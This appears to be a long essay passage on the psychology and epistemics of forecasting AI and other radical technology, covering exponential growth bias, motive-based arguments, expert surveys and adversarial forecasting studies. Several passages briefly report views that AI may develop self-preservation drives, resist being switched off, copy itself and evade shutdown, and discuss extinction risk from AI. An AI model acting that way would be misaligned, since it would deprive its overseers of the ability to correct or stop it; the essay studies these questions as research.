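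According to a later paper that Wagenaar co-wrote, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people continued such series at a steady rate that was far too low, typically using less than a fifth of the true exponent. Someone using exactly a fifth would multiply the index by about 1.2 each year and predict roughly 400 for 1979.

However, 22,000 is the correct answer only if the growth continues. Most growth eventually levels off, and a participant might reasonably have expected something to check the pollution before it rose another 150-fold. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, avoided this problem by stating the growth rate in the question. In March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, they told Swiss university students that a country had 974 infections, growing by 26% a day, and asked them to estimate the number after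 30 days without a calculator. The answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000, and 90% of the students guessed too low.

A second group was told that infections doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate. Their median guess was 256,000, and 67% guessed too low. With slower growth of 9% a day, or a doubling every eight days, the correct answer was about 13,000. The median guess was 5,000 among students who saw the percentage and 15,000 among those who saw the doubling time. When Schonger and Sele asked how others had answered the fast-growth question, 83% of the percentage group and 91% of the doubling group said that most people would have guessed too low.

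Other experiments found much the same. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends on scatterplots. The participants' estimates were accurate for straight lines but often too low for exponential curves. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people do better with falling numbers, so technological progress might be easier to present as falling costs. The bias can also affect opinions about policy. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues (2020) found that simple instruction about exponential growth improved Americans' estimates of the epidemic and made them more supportive of distancing.

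Proponents often apply these findings to AI. In *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog recalls that effective altruists foresaw the pandemic by taking exponential growth seriously, and points out that if the length of the tasks AI can do doubles twice a year, it will increase a millionfold in a decade. The arithmetic is correct, but exponential growth doesn't continue indefinitely. The infections in Schonger and Sele's question, doubling every three days, would exceed the world's population within ten weeks, so their growth would have to slow before then. Forecasters also need to know when growth will slow, which the experiments don't test.

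The most direct attempt to test whether people misjudge exponential growth in technology is *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), by the business-school researcher Nathan Meikle. In September 2017, he asked Americans when computers would be able to do various things, including four that they had already done. The median answers for those four ranged from 2020 to 2030. Participants expected a computer to beat a professional poker player in 2020, though one had done so in January 2017, and 15% thought that computers would never identify types of cancer. This shows that many people had not kept up with AI, but they could have missed the news without misjudging exponential growth. Meikle also tested exponential growth itself, but he used money in a bank account rather than technology.

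In another of his studies, he asked 388 members of the public the same questions that earlier surveys had asked AI experts. He expected the public to give later dates, but they gave earlier ones. The public's median date for a 50% chance of machines being able to do most human jobs was 2040, while the experts had said about 2045. For passing an hour-long Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in typed conversation, the public said 2030 and the experts 2040. The comparison is rough because the experts had answered several years earlier, but it doesn't support the idea that ordinary intuition makes advanced AI seem further away.

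Meikle also mentions a pilot study in which the public's median estimate for when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States was 2055. Stuart Russell told him that it would probably not happen until 2025 or 2030, and considered himself more pessimistic than most experts. At the end of 2026, self-driving cars still cover far less than 90% of those miles.

Exponential growth bias is therefore well established, but its effect on beliefs about technology is mostly conjecture. It is least convincing as an explanation for published skeptics such as Modis and Thorstad, who fit curves and calculate growth rates. If they are wrong, it is because of their assumptions. People who know about the bias can still make the mistake. *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, a University of Kansas article about two experiments that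 Meikle and Bryan Bonner published in 2024, illustrates the bias with a penny doubled 64 times. It gives the result as more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

### Attachment to the familiar

Status quo bias is an irrational preference for things as they are. In one experiment, researchers gave some students a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered each group a swap. About nine in ten kept what they had, although students who could choose freely between the two split fairly evenly.

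In 2006 Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a way to detect status quo bias in debates about human enhancement. If someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad, the test is to ask whether lowering it would be good. For example, a critic might think it would be bad for people to live to 160 on average, but would hardly want them to die at 40. The critic then has to explain why the best average lifespan happens to be close to the present one. Without an explanation, there is some reason to suspect bias.

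There can be good reasons to keep a trait at its current level, since evolution may have balanced it against others, or the change itself may be risky or expensive. Bostrom and Ord therefore added a second version of their reversal test. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to damage everyone's intelligence slightly, and a safe gene therapy would make up for the loss. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone will become more intelligent than before unless somebody intervenes. A person who would not intervene seems to have no deep objection to higher intelligence, and may have been objecting mainly to the change.

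The reversal test concerns whether a change would be good, so it can't show that the change is feasible or near. Someone could fail it and still be right that nobody will live to 160 this century. It is most useful against people who won't examine the science because they think longer lives are undesirable. Bostrom and Ord relied on thought experiments, and the experiments with mugs and chocolate tested choices between possessions. The same bias plausibly makes people doubt forecasts about technology, but this is still a conjecture.

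People may also reject a forecast just because it sounds absurd. Kevin Kelly, on his blog The Technium, takes from Clarke the idea that any believable prediction will be wrong and any correct one unbelievable. Kelly calls this the futurist's dilemma but gives no figures to support it. Even if it were true, it would be little help in choosing among forecasts, because most absurd predictions could still be wrong.

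Alan Turing offered a better explanation in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. People have seen thousands of machines, he wrote, and found each of them ugly, limited in its behavior and useless for any purpose but its own, so they naturally conclude that all machines must be like this. Turing thought the reasoning was sound in form but based on too small a sample, as when English children decide that everybody speaks English. Careful people could make this mistake, and proponents could correct it by showing them a machine that behaves differently. However, Turing was guessing at how people reason and reported no study of it.

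One of Meikle's experiments comes close to testing whether absurdity matters. He told 909 people that machines would come to help with or replace people in essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055, depending on the group. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 3.99 for 4516 and 3.63 for 2055. Sensible people would also agree more with the later date, since anything that happens by 2055 will have happened by 4516, so the difference doesn't show that the earlier date sounded more absurd, though it may have. If anything, the difference is surprisingly small for an extra 2,461 years.

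### Fear of the conclusion

In the same 1950 paper, Turing listed nine objections to the idea of thinking machines. One, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so people should hope and believe that machines can't do it. Turing admitted that hardly anyone puts it so openly, but he thought it affected most people who considered the subject, because people like to believe they are superior to the rest of creation. He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, who value thinking most. He didn't consider the objection worth refuting and suggested consoling those who held it.

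Turing offered no evidence for this, but Meikle's dissertation includes two experiments on it. In one, he divided 802 people into two groups. The first group chose how many times more intelligent humans or computers are than the other, and how fast computers are improving each year. Meikle then showed them what their answers implied. Someone who said that humans were 1,000 times as intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year was told that computers would be about 600,000 times as intelligent as humans in 50 years. The second group answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans. Average agreement with the result was 4.29 out of 7 in the first group and 4.54 in the second. Among people who had chosen growth of 50% a year or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89.

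Meikle concludes that people resist the idea of machines surpassing humans because they dislike it. Dislike may be part of the reason, but surpassing humans is also harder than surpassing chimpanzees. A participant who doubted that the growth would last 50 years could reasonably be more doubtful that machines would surpass humans than chimpanzees, even without fearing it.

In the other experiment, 639 people read forecasts such as that machines would be able to do most human tasks by 2060. Some read only the forecast, while others also read either that the machines would free people to pursue their passions or that they would cause mass unemployment. Average agreement across four such forecasts was 4.16 for the plain version, 4.15 for the pleasant one and 3.66 for the unpleasant one. This is the best evidence for Turing's suggestion, because agreement dropped when the added consequence was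 unpleasant but not when it was pleasant. Even so, some participants may have accepted that machines would do the work and doubted only that mass unemployment would follow, as many economists do. Separating these beliefs would have required asking participants about the capability alone after they had read about its consequences.

Meikle and Bonner's *Unaware and Unaccepting* examines the same two biases. In the university's article, Meikle says there is "a chance" that people are sticking their heads in the sand, which is about as much as his results support. The effects are real but small. His participants were members of the public recruited online, so the results are weak evidence about researchers who have studied the question for years.

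In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, the British futurist David Wood draws on Ernest Becker's *The Denial of Death*, which argued that people build religions and cultures partly to numb their dread of dying. Wood suggests that people feel a similar dread at the thought that superintelligence might wipe out humanity or make it unimportant, and therefore welcome any argument that AI is overhyped, that it is like earlier technologies or that someone could always unplug it. He adds that some critics want the mind to be more than a mechanism, because a mind that no machine could match might also survive the death of the brain.

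Wood gives no data, and his idea would be hard to test because he thinks much of the fear is unconscious. Psychologists have tested Becker's theory more generally by reminding people of death and measuring whether they defend their beliefs more strongly. Many early studies found that they did, but Many Labs 4, a large attempt to repeat one of the classic experiments, found no such effect. Wood also says that the arguments he lists deserve examination on their merits. One of them is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for AI as a normal technology, and attributing that case to fear would not address its evidence about electric motors and hospital software.

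Critics also attribute proponents' views to fear, saying that their hopes for longer lives come from a fear of death. Fear of superintelligence does not always lead people to dismiss it, either. The campaigners who retell Szilard's story on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* fear superintelligence as much as anyone, and they oppose it because they think someone could build it.

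## What a motive can and cannot show

People on both sides attribute their opponents' views to status-seeking, fear or greed. Even when they are right about the motive, the view itself may be true or false. Judging a belief solely by its origin is known as the genetic fallacy. For example, someone who learned from a habitual liar that Canberra is the capital of Australia has still learned something true.

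In an essay from the 1940s, the novelist C. S. Lewis named a common form of this mistake "Bulverism", after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. As a small boy, Bulver hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers that his father says so only because he is a man. The boy concludes that he never needs to refute a claim, since he can assume it is wrong and explain why his opponent believes it.

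Lewis compared the proper method to checking a bank balance. If a man adds up his accounts and concludes that he is rich, a friend who suspects wishful thinking has to check the sums. The man's wishes may explain a mistake once the friend has found one, but they are irrelevant if the sums are right. Similarly, David Wood's theory that people dread superintelligence might explain an error in a skeptic's reasoning, but it can't show that there is one.

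Even an unreliable source is often right. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, gives the example of a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and so gets about half of them right. Arguing that a belief is false because of its origin requires showing that beliefs with that origin are usually false. Such origins are rare, though one might be a teenager's determination to disagree with his parents about everything.

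Klement also says that a belief's origins do matter when people offer the existence of the belief as evidence for it. For instance, someone might argue that most researchers doubt superintelligence is near, and that the best explanation is that researchers know their field. A critic can then fairly reply that another explanation fits better, such as a fear of looking foolish. If the reply succeeds, it removes one reason to doubt that superintelligence is near, but it is not a reason to expect it.

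### Discounting testimony

Most readers can't check a claim about chip design or cell repair, so they rely partly on trust in the critic. How much trust is justified depends on how much the critic's claims would change if the facts were different.

Suppose a reader gives a prospect even odds of being real, and then a critic denies it. Out of 100 real prospects and 100 false ones, this critic would deny 90 of the real ones and 95 of the false ones. After the denial, the chance that the prospect is real is 90 in 185, or about 49%, so the reader has learned almost nothing from it.

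A more discerning critic might deny 20% of real prospects and 80% of false ones. A denial from this critic would lower the chance that a prospect is real to 20%.

| | Habitual critic | Discerning critic |
|---|---|---|
| Denies a real prospect | 90% | 20% |
| Denies a false prospect | 95% | 80% |
| Chance it is real after a denial | 49% | 20% |
| Chance it is real after an endorsement | 67% | 80% |

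The habitual critic's endorsements are much stronger evidence than the denials, because they are rare and twice as likely when the prospect is real as when it isn't. Ten such critics, each judging independently, would lower the chance only to about 37% if they all denied the prospect, so their combined denials would be weaker evidence than one discerning critic's denial. The evidence would be weaker still if they all shared the same motive or repeated one another.

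Discovering a motive can therefore raise the reader's estimate back toward the original 50%, but not above it. A denial would be evidence for the prospect only if the critic, like the contrary teenager, denied real prospects more often than false ones.

A critic's motive also doesn't determine how much to discount the critic's judgment. A roboticist may want to look sober in front of funders and still be very good at telling a working machine from a staged demonstration. The motive matters only if it narrows the gap between how often the roboticist denies true claims and how often they deny false ones, and nobody has measured those rates for any of the critics in this dispute. There is little evidence that concern for reputation changed what researchers believed, so a large discount would be hard to justify.

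A critic's motive does not show whether the critic's arguments are sound. Simon Newcomb's calculation about the weight of flying machines would have been just as easy to check if an enthusiast had made it. A biased critic may choose arguments selectively, so a reader who checks them all could still miss something important. That is a reason to look for what the critic left out, but the reader still has to answer the arguments the critic made.

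### What critics say proponents want

Critics have at least as many explanations for belief in radical change as proponents have for doubt. Dale Carrico, the rhetorician who coined "superlative technology discourse", sees a religious pattern in this belief. He compares transhumanists' hopes for superintelligence, very long lives and unlimited abundance to God's traditional attributes of omniscience, omnipotence and perfect goodness.

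The science journalist John Horgan was the token skeptic at a 2008 conference on the Singularity, where he debated Kurzweil. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) writes that believers are too smart to worship God, so they worship technology and hope it will let them live forever. He thinks technology billionaires also want money and power. He draws on *More Everything Forever*, a 2025 book by Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics. Becker shows audiences a clip in which Jeff Bezos calls stasis the greatest problem facing humanity, and another in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that climate change will not be particularly difficult to address with a powerful superintelligence.

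In these clips, the two men say what they hope for, but that doesn't show that hope produced their forecasts. A person who had calmly concluded that superintelligence was coming might also expect it to help with the climate.

Both writers offer more than claims about motives. Becker examines whether superintelligence, immortality and space colonization are feasible, and Horgan argues that science has stalled in important areas, with no breakthroughs against cancer since 2008. Readers can check the claim about cancer, which seems to be wrong, because immunotherapy drugs introduced since 2011 have greatly lengthened the lives of many people with advanced melanoma. Horgan's error doesn't show that he fears the future. Nor can we conclude that aging is incurable because Kurzweil wants to live forever.

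The web developer Maciej Cegłowski defended judging believers from the outside in a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*. He imagined people in robes coming to the door to announce the arrival of a UFO. The homeowner could try to refute them point by point, but could also notice the robes, the remote compound and the habit of speaking in unison, and conclude that they belong to a cult. Cegłowski thought belief in superintelligence looked similar, with its promises of salvation and grandiose sense of mission.

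Discounting a prediction because the people making it resemble a cult is reasonable, since nobody has time to investigate every prophecy and cults have a terrible record. But this method depends on who is making the prediction, and that has changed since Cegłowski drew the comparison in 2016. In 2023, many leading AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signers could be wrong, but they didn't look like a fringe group. Cegłowski also offered arguments about the technology itself, which don't depend on the comparison.

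Proponents have replies to the charge of wishful thinking. Fear of death may help explain enthusiasm for life extension, but it hardly explains interest in bricklaying robots. Money can't explain why I. J. Good predicted an intelligence explosion in the 1960s, when he had no AI company to promote. And a resemblance to religion proves little, because surgeons now routinely restore sight to people blinded by cataracts, which earlier generations would have called a miracle.

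The charge of financial motive is strongest against company founders. Suppose a founder who needs investors has a 95% chance of announcing that AGI is near if it is, and a 90% chance if it is not. The announcement would raise a reader's estimate that AGI is near from 50% to about 51%. The same reasoning applies to a critic who habitually says that AGI is not near. Technical evidence from either would still need an answer.

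### The comparison with science denial

Baum compared skepticism about superintelligence with the tobacco industry's campaign of doubt, but mostly to warn about what might happen. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) goes further. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, borrows language from writing about climate change denial to define AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". He attributes doubt about the dangers of AI to ignorance of the literature, the wrong kind of expertise, psychological biases and conflicts of interest, and points out that researchers' careers and stock options depend on AI development continuing unhindered.

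Like Baum's comparison, this one fails mainly because AI's skeptics are disputing forecasts rather than established evidence. Yampolskiy partly concedes this, writing that the evidence of danger from future AI is "not as strong" because superintelligent systems don't exist and nobody can test them. He also says it is reasonable to call doubts about them skepticism. Yet he then recommends ways to reduce "denialism" among AI researchers, most of whom he criticizes for their views about future systems.

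The consensus Yampolskiy appeals to also differs from the one among climate scientists. He cites agreement within the AI safety community, along with several open letters. A person can become a climate scientist without any opinion about warming, but people usually go into AI safety because they already think AI is dangerous. In 2009 a panel of AI experts convened by the field's main American association was skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion. When skeptics cite the views of most AI researchers, Yampolskiy replies that two and two would not make five even if every mathematician thought so. He is right that agreement doesn't make a claim true, but that applies equally to agreement among safety researchers.

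His better point is that someone who builds AI may know little about how it could go wrong, just as an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put the emergency exits. But it doesn't follow that safety researchers are experts on whether or when anyone will build a superintelligence.

The argument he considers strongest has a similar gap. He says the denialist's position is scientifically unsound because, even if AI were harmless by default, someone could deliberately design a malevolent one. This addresses the belief that superintelligence will be harmless, but not the doubt that anyone can build it.

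Yampolskiy also dismisses several of Cegłowski's arguments as too weak to be worth describing and says their names hint at their quality, though he refers readers to replies by others. In one of them, "Einstein's Cat", Cegłowski argued that Einstein's intelligence would not have helped him get an unwilling cat into a carrier, so a superintelligence might have less power over the physical world than people assume. A reader may find this unconvincing, but it is an argument about the limits of intelligence, and serious skeptics have made it in less playful terms.

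To his credit, he declares a conflict of interest, since he would benefit if AI safety flourished. He also suggests asking impartial juries of scientists from other fields to evaluate the evidence. His main remedy for skepticism is education, because he thinks a sharp person would find it difficult to study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. Researchers have since gathered evidence on both proposals.

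### What divides informed people

If skeptics doubt mainly because they haven't read the arguments, people who know the subject better should doubt less. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Two-thirds were academic researchers, and about one in ten worked on AI safety. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

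The experts' answers clustered around two views of AI. Some saw it as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that the risk of catastrophe was overstated. Others expected AI to be more like an agent and to develop drives toward self-preservation and control. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought that such risks were generally overstated, and 42% that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about.

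Many respondents were unfamiliar with basic ideas in AI safety. One of these is instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

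Field suggests that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it, but the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Safety researchers in the sample both knew the terms and worried more, which by itself would produce some correlation. Only about a tenth of the people who received the survey by email answered it.

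The survey also included an experiment in which Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings: a summary of the problem of controlling AI by Stuart Russell, part of Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, a vivid account of near-term superintelligence by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Their opinions barely changed, and Field could not show that any reading had an effect. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants also spent only a few minutes reading, which teaches far less than an education in the subject would.

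The Forecasting Research Institute made a much longer attempt in a tournament it ran in 2022. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Superforecasters have outstanding records of predicting world events, usually no more than two years ahead. Neither group persuaded the other, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for concern.

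For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction below 1%. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They summarized each other's views and looked for questions that might change their minds. The skeptics also read a set of essays arguing for concern and questioned outside experts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

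The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. "Powerful AI" in the table means AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work.

| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
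|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Eight weeks of argument hardly narrowed the gap. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the skeptics' arguments. Each side could summarize the other's case much as its supporters did, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap. This counts against Yampolskiy's hopes for education, at least on this scale.

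Small changes of mind are common in projects of this kind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars questioned said that joint research with an opponent had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

The agreement in the table is more surprising, because both groups considered powerful AI very likely this century. The skeptics in this study therefore accepted that it was feasible. They expected a far longer delay than the other group did between powerful AI and AI running the world, and they doubted that it would want to kill everyone or find it easy to do so. Some also thought that intelligence would be of limited use without robots and other physical means of acting. Several considered even a 1% risk alarmingly high.

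Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for developments before 2030 that would bring the groups' views closer together. Participants and staff suggested about 250. One of the best was a finding by METR or a similar organization that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Learning whether it had happened was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only about 1.2 points.

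This is partly arithmetic. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of later raising it to 1%, because a one-in-ten chance of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. People with very low estimates must therefore expect most news to change those estimates little, however open-minded they are.

The deeper disagreement was over what to treat as normal. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals after a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the skeptics wanted demonstrations. This fits Fisher and Severini's view that technical expertise alone can't settle the dispute, though a demonstration of dangerous behavior could evidently change some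 minds.

Motives could still have played a part, as Rosenberg and colleagues mention. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. People may follow their peers to fit in, or because they assume their peers have learned something, and the study doesn't show which. But the researchers published participants' comments under aliases, which removed some of the incentive to express views for show, and the skeptics remained skeptical.

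In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one reader argued that AI safety researchers and superforecasters faced unequal pressure. If the researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, and stories of salvation and damnation give life a nearly religious meaning. Superforecasters would have lost little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. This at least explains how fear as well as hope could serve a believer's ego. But superforecasters may value their reputation for not overreacting to dramatic stories. The concerned group also lowered its median forecast by five points, which would be odd if its members were mainly protecting their own importance.

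## Who has to prove what

Clarke's first law favors whoever says that something is possible, and many proponents turn it into a rule of debate: a critic who calls a technology impossible has to prove it. A magazine followed this rule in the SENS Challenge, which offered a prize to any biologist who could show that Aubrey de Grey's program was unworthy of serious debate. Skeptics reply that people who make surprising claims should supply the evidence. The side with the burden of proof loses if nobody supplies evidence, so this disagreement matters most when evidence is scarce, as it is for machines that nobody has built.

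### What physics and nature allow

The proponents' argument has three premises:

1. If no law of physics forbids something, people can build it once they know enough.
2. Nature has already produced brains that think, hands that can pick up almost anything and animals that live for centuries.
3. Anyone who says that people can never build such things must therefore name the obstacle.

The first premise comes from the physicist David Deutsch. *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a reader's notes on his 2011 book, quotes his claim that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. He reasons that if people could never bring about some transformation, however much they knew, their failure would be a regularity of nature, which must be a law or follow from one. Another reader's notes, sive.rs' *The Beginning of Infinity*,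 include his example of a simple fusion reactor, which nobody could build when he wrote, although physicists were confident that no law forbade it.

Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, defines "possible" more exactly. He describes a task by its starting and final states, such as raw materials and a finished car. The task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could keep its ability to do so.

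But Deutsch's premise is about the actual laws of nature, and people know only some of them. In 1775 an inventor could have truthfully told the Academy of Sciences in Paris that no known law forbade his perpetual motion machine. So the absence of a known obstacle is evidence that a technology is feasible, but not proof. It is better evidence now than it was then, because physicists understand the matter in brains and computers far better than anyone in 1775 understood energy.

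Deutsch makes a more specific argument about AI in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He says that AGI must be possible because of the universality of computation. With the right program and enough time and memory, a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical object, including a brain, in as much detail as anyone likes. The weak point is that the time and memory required might be more than anyone could ever supply.

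Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog post about a fuller version of the essay, suggests a simpler argument: since the brain can think, it seems natural that a machine could too. The brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts, so general intelligence doesn't in itself need enormous resources, even if simulating a brain on a computer would.

Natural examples are most useful for ruling out bad objections, because an obstacle that would also stop brains from working can't be real. Fisher and Severini mention the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which facts matter in a situation without consulting an endless list of rules. Engineers may find it very hard to solve, but people cope with it constantly, so it can't be insoluble for every physical system. This test doesn't rule out John Searle's objection, because he thought something about biology might be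 essential. Fisher and Severini note that even if he was right, people might still reach superintelligence by modifying biological brains.

Examples from nature prove less the more the goal differs from them. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but Simon Newcomb's objection concerned machines big enough to carry people, and no living bird is that big. Brains show that human-level intelligence is possible, but nature offers no example of superintelligence, so its proponents need a further argument. One is Nick Bostrom's point that transistors are tens of millions of times faster than neurons. A machine no better designed than a brain might then think much faster than one. That seems plausible, but skeptics can reasonably question this engineering claim.

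Hands and long-lived animals are weaker examples than brains. A human hand shows that one gripper can handle both eggs and hammers, but it grows by itself, heals when damaged and has thousands of touch sensors. A roboticist has to match it with parts that a factory can make at a reasonable price. Bowhead whales can live for more than 200 years, so a mammal's body can last that long. But in Deutsch's terms, the whale performs a different task from the one life extension requires. It develops from a fertilized egg into an animal that ages slowly, whereas a treatment would have to slow or reverse aging in someone who is already 70.

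The third premise is fair to people who say "never", but many skeptics say only that they have seen no good reason to expect a technology. They haven't claimed that an obstacle exists, so they don't have to describe one. Critics can also have good evidence without knowing what the obstacle is, as the Paris academy did.

When critics do name an obstacle, it matters whether it applies to every design or only to some. Deutsch gives two true explanations of why a certain perpetual motion machine won't work: it would violate a conservation law, and its axle exerts too little torque on the wheel. An inventor who knew only about the axle might waste years improving it. Richard Smalley's objection to assemblers with fat, sticky fingers was like the explanation about the axle, since it didn't apply to a design without fingers. Landgrebe and Smith aim for a general obstacle when they argue that mathematics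 can't fully model systems like the brain. They accept the burden of proof that proponents place on them, whether or not they have met it.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't imply a date. Deutsch, for example, argues that AGI must be possible, but in the same essay he says that the field had made no progress in its six decades. He thought researchers lacked a philosophical understanding of how people create new explanations, and that a single idea might be all that was missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. Someone might have had that idea the following week or 300 years later.

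David Deutsch has since accepted a test for general intelligence in machines. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a conversation between Deutsch and Sam Altman on September 24, 2025. Altman asked about a future model that solved quantum gravity (the problem of reconciling quantum theory with gravity) and could explain why it chose the problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. The test would settle whether a machine had general intelligence only after someone had built the machine.

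A technology can be feasible long before it is used. We know fusion works because it powers the Sun, and physicists have been trying to build reactors since the 1950s, but no fusion plant yet sells electricity.

### Teapots and extraordinary claims

Skeptics have a rule that the astronomer Carl Sagan made famous as "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The philosopher Bertrand Russell had illustrated a similar idea in 1952 by imagining someone who claims that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to see, orbits the Sun between Earth and Mars. Nobody would believe this just because it can't be disproved.

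Bertrand Russell imagined a teapot orbiting the Sun between Earth and Mars to show that a claim doesn't deserve belief merely because nobody can disprove it. His argument is a good answer to anyone who expects superintelligence merely because nobody has shown it to be impossible. But the teapot is a poor comparison for AI research as a whole. It seems absurd largely because nobody has any idea how it could have got there. If several of the world's richest companies were trying to put a teapot into that orbit, and each attempt got closer than the last, it would be reasonable to start taking the claim seriously before anyone had seen the teapot.

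Another weakness of the rule about extraordinary claims is that people disagree about what is extraordinary. In 1995, someone who expected chips to keep improving at the same rate for another decade was predicting enormous change. But someone who expected the improvement to stop would have had more to explain, because the trend had already lasted for decades. A skeptic today can say that machines have never surpassed people in every kind of thinking, so the claim that they soon will is extraordinary. A proponent can reply that human brains are physical objects that think, and that it would be extraordinary if no other kind of physical object could.

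Fisher and Severini put the heavier burden of proof on people who consider the transformation inevitable. They think it takes something closer to faith than to science to be certain that a non-biological intelligence is possible, that history will keep working much as it has, and that progress will stay exponential.

The arithmetic supports the critics, since someone who is 90% sure of each of three independent claims should be only about 73% sure of all three together. However, the list of claims doesn't need to include exponential progress, because steady progress would also lead to AGI if the goal were close enough. The burden of proof is just as heavy for anyone who is certain that AGI will never come, while someone who gives it a 30% chance this century avoids both burdens.

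They also worry about the effects of believing that AGI is inevitable. If companies and governments are convinced that someone will build it, each has a reason to build it first. They write that if AGI ever does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. A forecast can therefore help cause the event it predicts, which makes the forecast more accurate but doesn't improve the original reasons for it.

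### From burdens to probabilities

A court needs a rule about the burden of proof because it has to find for one side or the other, but a forecaster can say that something has an 8% chance. In forecasting, the equivalent of the burden is the prior probability, which is the probability a person gives a claim before examining the specific evidence for it. To bring a prior of one in a thousand to even odds, the evidence must be about a thousand times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. For a prior of one in ten, nine times is enough. Sagan's rule is much the same idea in words.

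In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky used priors to examine the common reaction that predictions of radical change are "too wild". He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which later funded the study of skeptics and concerned forecasters. He defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to cause a qualitatively different future, in particular by automating nearly all the work that advances science and technology. He estimated the chance of its arrival at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

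Karnofsky admits this sounded too wild to him at first. He thinks the reaction usually comes from looking at a claim in a simple way that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, if a founder says a new company will be the next Google, people think of all the other companies that never became that successful. They start with a low estimate of the company's chances, and the founder has to show what is different this time. Karnofsky looked for similar starting estimates for AI.

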